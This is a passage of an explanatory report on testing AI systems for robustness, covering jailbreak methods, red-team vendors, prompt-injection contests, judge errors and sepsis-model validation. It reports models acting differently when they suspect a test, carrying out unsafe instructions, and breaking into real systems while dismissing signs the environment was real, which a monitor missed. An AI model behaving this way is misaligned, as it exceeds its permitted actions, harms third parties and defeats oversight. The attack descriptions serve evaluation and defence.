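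For each goal, software generates attempts and sends them to the assistant. A judging model decides whether each reply gave the attacker what they wanted. If the goal is an action, such as an unauthorised refund, software can check the bank's records instead.

The last step is to calculate the attack success rate, for which there are two common formulas. Let $a_{ij}$ be attempt $j$ at goal $i$, and let $J(a_{ij})$ be 1 if the judge counts it as a success and 0 otherwise. With $n$ goals and $k$ attempts at each,

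$$\text{rate per attempt}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}J(a_{ij}),\qquad \text{rate per goal}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j\le k}J(a_{ij})$$

Suppose the bank has 50 goals and allows 20 attempts at each. If 100 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 30 goals, a supplier could truthfully report a success rate of either 10% of attempts or 60% of goals.

The rate per goal resembles the worst-case loss in the first section, since both measure the attacker's best result. But image researchers fixed the allowed changes in advance, so anyone could later score a better attack under the same limits, whereas the rate per goal covers only the attempts the software generated. Judges make mistakes, but if the judge is accurate, the rate is a lower limit on what a more capable attacker would achieve.

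### Tree of Attacks

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for jailbreaks. Anay Mehrotra was at both Yale and Robust Intelligence, and Manolis Zampetakis and Amin Karbasi were at Yale. Paul Kassianik, Hyrum Anderson, Yaron Singer and Blaine Nelson were at Robust Intelligence. Nelson had also co-written the 2006 taxonomy of attacks. The company's older tests had cited other people's research, so this paper linked its own research to its product much more closely.

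The team wanted a method that ran without human help, needed only to send prompts and read replies, and produced prompts in ordinary language. Existing gradient-based attacks generally needed the model's internal weights, which companies such as OpenAI keep private, and tended to produce meaningless strings that a filter can easily spot.

Their method uses two language models besides the target. An attacking model proposes variations on a forbidden request, and an evaluating model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. The evaluating model then scores the target's replies, and the next round starts from the best attempts.

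The method got GPT-4 to comply with 90% of a standard set of forbidden requests, using an average of 28.8 queries per request. The best earlier method of this type, PAIR, reached 60% with 37.7 queries. In a later revision of the paper, the method succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 78% for PAIR, and used 60% fewer queries. Each rate is the share of requests that succeeded, however many attempts they took. Mehrotra and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the replies and also checked them by hand.

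Removing parts of the method showed what each contributed. When the attacking model could propose only one variation per round, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. When the evaluating model discarded nothing, the success rate stayed fairly close to the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries.

An attacker who succeeds after about 29 messages is much harder to tell apart from a persistent customer than one who needs thousands. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed ten thousand or more test messages, and HiddenLayer's first product monitored for that kind of traffic.

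Cisco, which bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, now lists "algorithmic red teaming" among the company's innovations and promotes the 2023 paper on the same page. Cisco promises a jailbreak in less than a minute in the page's headline, but in minutes in the text below it. Algorithmic red teaming does meet a customer need, because software can repeat a full set of attacks every time a developer changes a prompt, which a team of people can't do.

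The method had little value as a trade secret, though, because it was public, and Mehrotra and colleagues wrote that it took only a few more lines of code than PAIR. Customers were presumably paying for someone to maintain the attacks, run them and write up the results. The paper's findings were also awkward for firewall vendors, because the attack still had a high success rate, with fewer than 50 queries, on models protected by Llama-Guard, a filter that replaces harmful replies with a refusal.

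### Open tools for language models

Free toolkits appeared for language models, as they had for image classifiers. NVIDIA developed garak, which scans a language model for known kinds of weakness. In *Red team your AI model with garak*, Aracan (2026) recommends it to a team that has just released an internal chatbot built on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Such a team has no supplier who might have tested the finished chatbot, so a free scanner is a sensible first step.

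Microsoft's PyRIT automates attacks on generative AI systems. According to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026), PyRIT is mainly for security researchers who look for weaknesses in finished systems from outside. In May 2026 Microsoft added RAMPART, which builds on PyRIT but is for engineers developing agents. The company wanted safety to become "a continuous engineering discipline rather than a periodic checkpoint".

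Promptfoo is a command-line tool and library that developers use to evaluate applications and to attack them. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company behind Promptfoo, it said that more than 25% of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. This figure comes from the buyer and could include companies where a single developer tried the software once.

Like CleverHans, these public tools can't include an attack designed for one particular system. Check Point's *Automated Red Teaming for AI* advertises such attacks, fitted to a customer's own prompts and controls instead of taken from generic lists. A skilled enough team could also write them itself and run them with the free tools.

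### What "AI firewall" came to mean

Robust Intelligence's first AI firewall checked records for faults such as a birth year in a field for ages. In 2024, Calcalist still described it as a tool for detecting and fixing a model's mistakes. For language models, "AI firewall" came to mean a filter on prompts and outputs. One classifier checks the user's message and any attached document before they reach the model, and another checks its reply before the user sees it. Vendors also call these filters guardrails or runtime protection.

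Lakera, a company with offices in Zurich and San Francisco, sold a filter of this kind. When Check Point (2025) agreed to buy Lakera, it reported a detection rate above 98%, a false positive rate below 0.5% and a delay of less than 50 milliseconds. The announcement does not identify the test data, so these figures are hard to compare with other results. A false positive rate of 0.5% would still block about 1,000 of every 200,000 legitimate messages.

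The filter is usually a machine learning model too, so both of the older robustness problems apply to it. Customers may start writing in ways its training data did not include, and attackers can rephrase a message until it passes. Lakera responds by continuing to collect attacks through Gandalf, a public game in which people try to trick a language model. Check Point counts more than 80 million attack patterns from the game. This should help against tricks that many people try. But spammers and filters kept adapting to each other in the game that Dalvi and colleagues described, and language models seem unlikely to end that cycle.

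### Security companies buy the testers

From 2024, established companies bought many of the start-ups. The table lists six purchases that the buyer or a news outlet has confirmed.

| Company | Buyer | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August or October 2024 | $400 million, reported |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Completed July 2025 | About $500 million, reported |
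| CalypsoAI | F5 | Announced September 2025, since completed | $180 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | Announced September 2025, since completed | $300 million, estimated |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced March 2026 | Not given |
| Haize Labs | Beacon Software | Announced September 2026 | Not disclosed |

Calcalist wrote that Cisco's purchase was completed at the end of August 2024, but Cisco dates it to October. Calcalist may have meant the signing. Cisco did not disclose the price, so Calcalist took its figure of $400 million from US reports.

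Calcalist also put Robust Intelligence's revenue at about $10 million and its staff at 70. Calcalist's earlier profile of Singer had mentioned sales of tens of millions of dollars, which now looks too high. Cisco paid about 40 times revenue, which suggests it mainly wanted the technology and the people. It had invested $5 million a year earlier, and it matched the best of three other offers. Singer said the company could have been worth a billion dollars, but only after more than four years. He also said Cisco's existing systems would spread the product further than another round of funding would.

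The sale could indicate either strong or weak demand. Four companies wanted to buy the business, but after five years its sales were still small and its own founder thought the market was immature. The buyers' interest would make sense despite the small sales if security companies expected their customers to need these tools soon and did not want to build them from scratch.

The next three deals followed much the same logic. Palo Alto Networks confirmed its purchase of Protect AI in *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025) and said the combined product would scan model files, test models by attacking them and protect them in use. The news site GeekWire estimated the price at $500 million, according to Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025). F5 agreed to pay $180 million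 for CalypsoAI, which had raised just over $40 million. When it completed the purchase, F5 introduced AI Guardrails and AI Red Team, which correspond to the earlier pairing of firewall and stress test.

Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* gives an estimated price for Lakera and lists similar purchases by Cato Networks, SentinelOne and Tenable. The trade report *Check Point completes acquisition of Lakera to secure the world's AI transformation* confirms that the deal closed. The four purchases by network security companies total about $1.4 billion, although three of the prices are press figures.

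A bank that buys network firewalls from one of these companies can add the AI tools to its existing contract. It also gets its tests and filter from one supplier, which can turn a successful attack into a new filter rule. But the filter may then miss the same attacks as the tests, as in Robust Intelligence's original product.

The two purchases in 2026 differed from earlier ones because the buyers build or use AI themselves. OpenAI plans to make Promptfoo's tests part of Frontier, its platform for building and running agents. Beacon, which bought Haize Labs, is a Toronto holding company with 45 software businesses, whose customers include campgrounds and construction companies. Haize Labs had tested models for leading AI developers since 2024, and its team will become Beacon's applied research group (Dina, 2026, *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong*).

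Investors still funded an independent company, Alice (formerly ActiveFence), which spent eight years cataloguing harmful material on the internet and now uses that archive to attack AI models before release. Alice raised $140 million in August 2026, bringing its total funding to $280 million, Dina (2026) reported in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*. Bloomberg reported a valuation close to $1 billion, while Israeli outlets reported $700 million to $800 million.

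### Where the tests for distribution shift went

The merged products seem to include little of the drift testing that made up much of the original software. A quarterly filing by Palo Alto Networks from late 2025 lists the five parts of its AI security platform: model security, posture management (roughly, checking how systems are set up), red-teaming, runtime security and agent security. The filing doesn't describe any of them as a test for distribution shift.

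Check Point advertises a check for "regression and drift". The software repeats its attacks after someone updates the model, changes a prompt or adds a capability, and looks for new risks. Drift tests in the older sense instead look for changes in the inputs while the model stays the same.

The newer check is useful, especially for a bank whose supplier can update the model at any time. But suppose a change in interest rates brings many more mortgage questions, which the assistant handles worse than others. Its overall error rate will rise, as the fraud model's did when phone payments grew, even though nobody has attacked or changed it. Repeating the same attacks would give about the same result as before, so the check would miss the rise.

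The change is partly practical, because a drift test needs a reference dataset and a company that rents a language model usually doesn't have its training data. The company can compare this month's questions with last month's, but that shows only whether the questions have changed, not whether they are unfamiliar to the model. Checking the answers is also slow because someone has to judge them. Attacks that pursue a list of goals are easier to package, and a successful one makes a more alarming demonstration.

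A test's absence from a product list is weak evidence that the test no longer exists. Cisco may still offer the old tests to some customers, and free tools such as Alibi Detect remain available. Evaluation and monitoring products, like those Haize Labs sold, can also track the quality of answers over time. The sales pitch has clearly changed, however. The first buyers mostly wanted help with ordinary data faults and with approval from their risk departments, whereas security companies sell the merged products to security teams. The bank's fraud model and assistant both still need tests for shift, which the bank may have to buy or build separately.

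### Attackers built by the developer

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it released the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In July 2026 it announced a far more automated approach, using a model called GPT-Red that attacks other models. OpenAI trained GPT-Red together with a group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for causing a valid failure, and the defenders for both resisting the attack and completing their original task. If resisting attacks had been enough, a defender could have earned its reward by refusing everything.

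This is a version of the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues had used on images, with a language model in place of the gradient search. It also brought back threat models, which the default settings of Robust Intelligence's tests had left out. Each training scenario had its own threat model, which stated what GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counted as success.

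In one test, GPT-Red and human red-teamers separately attacked GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, in a copy of an earlier prompt injection contest. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, which succeeded in 84% of them, while the humans succeeded in 13%. The announcement does not give the number of attempts or the time spent by each side, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in effort. The result is still strong evidence that an automated attacker can find weaknesses that people miss.

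OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack a working vending machine run by an AI agent in its office. GPT-Red developed its attacks on a simulation, much as the PDF attackers had used a substitute model, and then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancelled another customer's order.

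OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts at what the company calls direct prompt injection. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for such attacks, it failed one sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. The 0.05% figure may overstate the model's robustness, because it could have learned the peculiarities of GPT-Red's attacks, as some of the image networks did with one-step attacks. OpenAI reports that training the attacker further uncovered new threats.

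The company keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use it. This precaution is reasonable, but it also stops outsiders from repeating the tests. In *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone for the New Vendor AI Red Team*, an analysts' note from the research firm Gartner, Schmidt and Xu (2026) expect similar testing to become a baseline for AI vendors, and expect vendors that adopt it to earn customers' trust. Whether that trust is deserved depends partly on who else can check the results.

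### Can testers be independent of the companies that pay them?

Few testers of leading models are free of ties to the companies that sell them. The company Alice works for Anthropic, Google and Cohere. Its chief executive declined to tell Bloomberg which models it had tested, citing confidentiality. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company, helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release and runs public contests in which people attack AI agents for prize money. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's October 2026 contest on prompt injection.

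A tester who depends on a few large customers may not want to embarrass them. Customers can also influence the result without dishonesty by choosing which model to submit, setting the goals and the deadline, and deciding what to publish. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo creates another conflict of interest, because a bank might use Promptfoo to compare an agent built on OpenAI's model with one built on a competitor's.

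Companies that sell filters have the opposite incentive. If Check Point or F5 finds many weaknesses in the bank's assistant, the bank has more reason to buy protection from that company. Their tests are therefore unlikely to be too gentle at first, but may become so once the bank uses the seller's filter, because a bad result would then reflect on the filter.

There are good arguments on the other side. Some tests need access that only the developer can give. According to Kahn, Gray Swan's private contests sometimes use models without their usual safeguards, and the participants are vetted and sign nondisclosure agreements. Developers also benefit from learning about a weakness before criminals do, and OpenAI published GPT-Red's successes against its own models. Contestants are rewarded for breaking a model, whoever sponsors the prize. Because Promptfoo's main tool is open source, a bank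 that doubts it can read the code and run an unmodified copy. OpenAI has promised to keep developing the open-source version.

The contests have a different problem, a shortage of skilled people. In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, skilled participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. If most of the remaining experts work for AI developers or security vendors, independent second opinions will be harder to get.

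Microsoft started its External Red Team Alliance in July 2026 to widen the group, with gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no single internal team has all the languages and specialist knowledge that testing requires. The announcement quotes Nicolas Papernot, who led the CleverHans report and is now a professor in Toronto. Microsoft attached no conditions to the money and asked for no product work in return.

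*Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI* (Pistorius, 2026) and NYU (2026) both report gifts of $25,000. If all 18 gifts were that size, they would total $450,000. A gift of $25,000 doesn't pay for much extra testing. It is also unlikely to make a laboratory give up its independence, though a researcher who hopes for a second gift might be a little kinder to Microsoft than to its competitors.

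Companies that sell AI also help design tests that governments may later use. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work with NIST on methods and datasets for adversarial assessments. Microsoft knows how its systems fail in practice, so leaving it out would waste that knowledge. But a company that helps write a test will find it easier to pass. Accrediting testers would not remove this advantage unless others also helped design the tests.

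When a paid tester finds an attack that works, the bank can repeat it, so the tester's independence doesn't matter. Independence matters more when the tester reports few or no successful attacks, because the value of that report depends on how hard the tester tried, which the bank can't tell from the success rate. Before relying on such a report, the bank should ask who chose the goals, how many attempts the tester made, and whether the tester was free to publish a bad result.

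## What a passed robustness test can show

Suppose a supplier makes 100 attempts to break the bank's assistant, none succeeds, and the bank concludes that the assistant is robust to attack. That conclusion depends on several premises:

1. The supplier made enough attempts to find a failure rate that the bank would care about.
2. The attacks were as good as those the assistant will face in use.
3. Whoever judged the replies could recognise a successful attack.
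4. The model had not learned the test in training, and behaved as it would with real customers.
5. The test environment was set up the way the testers believed.

### The number of attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. For 100 attempts, this chance is 5% when $p$ is about 3%. The supplier's clean result therefore rules out success rates above 3% at 95% confidence, but it does not distinguish a rate of 2% from zero. The limit after $n$ clean attempts is roughly $3/n$, so the supplier would need about 3,000 clean attempts to lower it to 0.1%.

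Even a small success rate per attempt matters if attackers can keep trying. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is $1-0.99^{500}$, or about 99%. To keep an attacker's overall chance below 5%, the bank needs a rate per attempt of about 0.01%, and showing that takes roughly 29,000 test attempts with no successes.

Real attempts are often not independent. The supplier may have sent ten attacks ten times each. If an attack that fails once fails every time, the test amounts to only ten independent attempts, and the limit rises from 3% to 26%.

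An average success rate can also combine goals of very different difficulty. A 1% rate could mean a 1% chance on every goal, in which case 500 attempts at any one of them will almost certainly succeed. It could also mean certain success on one goal in a hundred and none on the rest, in which case repeated attempts make no difference. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 100 harmful prompts while varying how random its answers were. The average success rate per attempt hardly changed except at the most random settings, but how success was spread across the prompts changed a lot. An average rate per attempt is therefore not enough to predict what a persistent attacker will achieve.

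### Attackers who adapt

Attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts may be better than their first. A test that uses a fixed list of attacks doesn't account for this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Most of the 12 failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to the defence, much as the image defences had years earlier.

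The attackers in that study had plenty of computing power because it tested whether the defences could be broken at all, however much computation that took. A bank may mostly face people who copy a trick from the internet and give up when it fails. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are easy to deploy and still stop some unsophisticated attacks. But many successful attacks looked harmless, and a filter strict enough to catch them would raise many more false alarms. The filters they tested already raised more false alarms than the other defences. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of honest messages and a typical conversation has ten messages, it will interrupt about one honest conversation in ten.

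What a passed test shows also depends on who attacked the system and when. On a selected set of cases in the 2025 study, human attackers as a group succeeded every time, while an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Red far outperformed human testers in the company's own comparison. Testing by human experts may therefore have been the strongest test available in one year but not in the next.

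A filter that passes today can also go out of date quickly. At Sangfor, a Chinese security company, staff needed from a few days to a couple of weeks to update a filter by hand for each new threat, and could handle three or four threats a month. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mostly automated process that cut the update time to between 16 and 24 hours. Over two months, it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, which has an interest in showing that unchanging filters go out of date. Still, the arrival of 15 new threats in two months is a good reason to put an expiry date on a test result.

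### A contest with 464 attackers

The best public evidence on adaptive attacks against agents comes from a contest that Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped with the analysis. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

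The contest had 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In one, an agent checks a user's email, and the attacker wants it to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave that message out of the summary. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply didn't reveal this to the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a judging model checked the reply.

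Attackers controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a file. They could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the contest's success rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That is reasonable given what the attackers knew, but the contest also limited their effort. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so a longer contest would probably have produced more.

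Attackers' success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The final results cover 37 scenarios, after the organisers left out four from a trial round. Attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. A buyer who saw only the 0.5% figure might not realise that Claude Opus 4.5 had failed in more than a third of the scenarios.

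These numbers also illustrate attempts that are not independent. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts. If participants had spread them evenly over the scenarios and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios. They broke 13, so the successes came from relatively few scenarios, either because these were easier or because participants concentrated on them.

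After the contest, the researchers tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same pattern. A supplier whose attacks were collected on weak models could therefore give a stronger model a perfect score without having tested it much. A large library of attacks can also contain few different ideas, since one group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

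Attacks that had worked once did not always work again, even on the same model. A bank that fixes a weakness and repeats the attack could therefore mistake a chance failure for evidence that the fix worked. An attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row by chance in one case out of eight, so the bank should repeat it at least five times before concluding that the fix worked.

The models in the contest are now about a year old, so the ranking is of little use to a buyer. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that effort was uneven and that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. The findings about transfer and repetition will probably hold for longer than the individual scores.

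### Mistakes by the judge

When a judging model decides whether an attack succeeded, its mistakes can distort the result in either direction.

Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks. In 20 attempts at one goal, an assistant that never fails still has an 18% chance of at least one recorded failure. In a test with 50 such goals, about nine would have a recorded failure. For an assistant that passes, missed attacks matter more. If the judge misses half of the successful attacks, a clean result in 100 attempts is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 6%, instead of 3%.

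*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judging models' verdicts with human labels on 6,642 replies from models under attack. On a balanced sample of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. One judge's AUROC on replies from a Llama model ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. Voting among several judges is not reliable either, because sometimes they all gave the same wrong answer.

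These were hard cases because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The judges and the models under attack were also fairly old. But marked replies are the ones that a test counts as successful attacks. In one comparison, the researchers corrected for false positives by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of marked replies that really were harmful. The attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after this correction.

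This correction cannot recover successes that the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the replies it marked as safe. To account for them, testers have to read some of those replies, or test the judge on known successes and count how many it catches.

Judges also affect comparisons. A supplier might report that a new filter cut the success rate from 65% to 40%, but if it also changed the judge, the bank can't tell which change caused the drop. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing, which requires the same kind of attacker, goals, definition of success and way of counting attempts. They liken a mismatch to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

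### Leaked tests and recognised tests

If a model was trained on the test, a pass may only show that it memorised the answers. The contest organisers published few of the successful attacks, but they gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but a later model could then resist the same attacks because it was trained on them. New scenarios reduce the problem, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds of the contest between the start of 2026 and August.

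A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the questions. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. The AUROC ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Because the models were asked, the result does not show how often they consider the question unprompted, or whether they then act differently.

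A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it believes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In the robot-control tests in *SayDo* (2026), one model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the other episodes. The two groups may have contained different kinds of episode, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one case, the model wrote that refusing might be the right answer but that it was probably expected to carry out the unsafe instruction, and it then did so.

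Experiments that directly changed models' reasoning have also produced conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another that found small effects at most. Counting such thoughts can't settle whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

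This gives the bank a reason to make its tests look like ordinary work. A copy of a real invoice with one hidden instruction added is harder to recognise as a test than an invented customer with an implausible name. The bank can also compare the assistant's behaviour in tests with logs of its real use.

### A test environment connected to the internet

Testers can be wrong about their own test setup. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

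The first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 test records and missed one of the four because it overlooked a set of records that also involved internet access. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. The company also changed its explanation. In July it said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, and it regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

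Anthropic had not seen signs of misbehaviour this severe in its pre-release tests. The company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. An automatic monitor designed to catch reckless behaviour would probably also have missed the most serious incident. It flagged about half of the model's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could. That reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated.

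Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their rates hard to interpret. A lower rate in the simulation is therefore only moderate evidence of better behaviour on a real network.

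### Consistency on ordinary questions

Most of the assistant's users are not attackers, so the bank also needs to know how reliably it handles ordinary requests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group differ only in details such as names, order or layout.

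Each model answered every question six times. If it was right $c$ times, the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

With five right answers out of six, the ordinary score is 83%, but this stricter score is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the strict scores of the four questions in a group gives the chance of getting all 16 answers right. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries but averaged 86% on the group measure.

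Small differences on single tries can become large ones when every answer in a group has to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the group measure. Refusals to answer harmless questions account for 4.4 of those points.

Errors were concentrated on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 tries at a question right about 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4%, because most of its mistakes were on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same one. A bank that uses a second model to check the first should therefore expect the second to miss more errors than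 it would if the two failed independently.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and more reasoning helped little with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its group score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A good result on typed questions is weak evidence that the assistant will correctly read customers' photographs of invoices.

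These scores probably understate reliability in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were complete, so the questions were not selected to target them. By comparison, individual volunteers or raters working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions in each group correctly, though nobody measured how consistent they would be over 16 answers.

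Judging was less of a problem here than in tests of harmful replies, because most questions have short, definite answers. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly right. The researchers also kept 432 of the questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

### What a good test report would state

A report that lets the bank check the premises would include:

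- the date and the exact system, including the model version, instructions, filters, tools and reasoning effort, and which changes to these would require a new test;
- what the attackers wanted, knew and could change, and whether they adapted their attacks to this system;
- where the goals and attacks came from, and whether the model's developer had seen them;
- the number of goals, attempts and successes, with the success rate per attempt and per goal;
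- the pass mark, chosen before the test, since a change of threshold can turn a warning into a pass;
- who or what judged the replies, and how often the judge was wrong in each direction on a sample that people checked;
- the false-alarm rate on ordinary messages, and how consistently the assistant answered repeated and reworded questions;
- how the testers confirmed that the environment was isolated, and how closely it resembled real use.

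Even a careful report may support a weaker claim than its headline number. Suppose testers make 60 attempts at each of 50 goals and the judge records no successes. If the attempts are independent and the judge is accurate, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.1% over all 3,000 attempts and about 5% for any single goal. If people then reread 300 randomly chosen replies and find no missed successes, they have ruled out only a rate above 1%, or 30 successes in the 3,000 attempts. The report should give 1% as the overall limit unless the testers have also shown that the judge catches nearly all the successes it is given.

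## Robustness in deployed systems: failures, surveys and field trials

Once a model is in use, its owner can compare its test results with how it actually performs. In two well-documented cases, a hospital warning system and a fleet of driverless taxis had problems that no attacker caused. Surveys and studies of real attacks give a rough idea of how often companies face the adversarial problems that much of the research addresses.

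### A sepsis model that missed two thirds of cases

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported and the 0.5 expected from guessing. With an alert at any score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%.

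Only 843 of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already started treatment in many of the 843 cases. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 flagged stays.

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said the tool performed worse than claimed because of how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health agencies use, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition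 was of little use to a hospital. A shift between hospitals is another plausible explanation, since the tumour models in WILDS also had problems at new hospitals.

The first version also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics, and the score jumps at 10:15. A test that treats the later score as a prediction will count it as a success, even though it told the doctor nothing new. More held-out data with the same labels, a drift test or a simulated attack would not reveal this problem. Finding it requires deciding when a warning would still be useful, which is part of validation because it depends on the model's intended use.

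*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside studies. At the low end, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a revised sepsis model that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems that had switched. The old model kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients.

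The table gives the new model's results. To compare the sites, the researchers set each alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded from the test |
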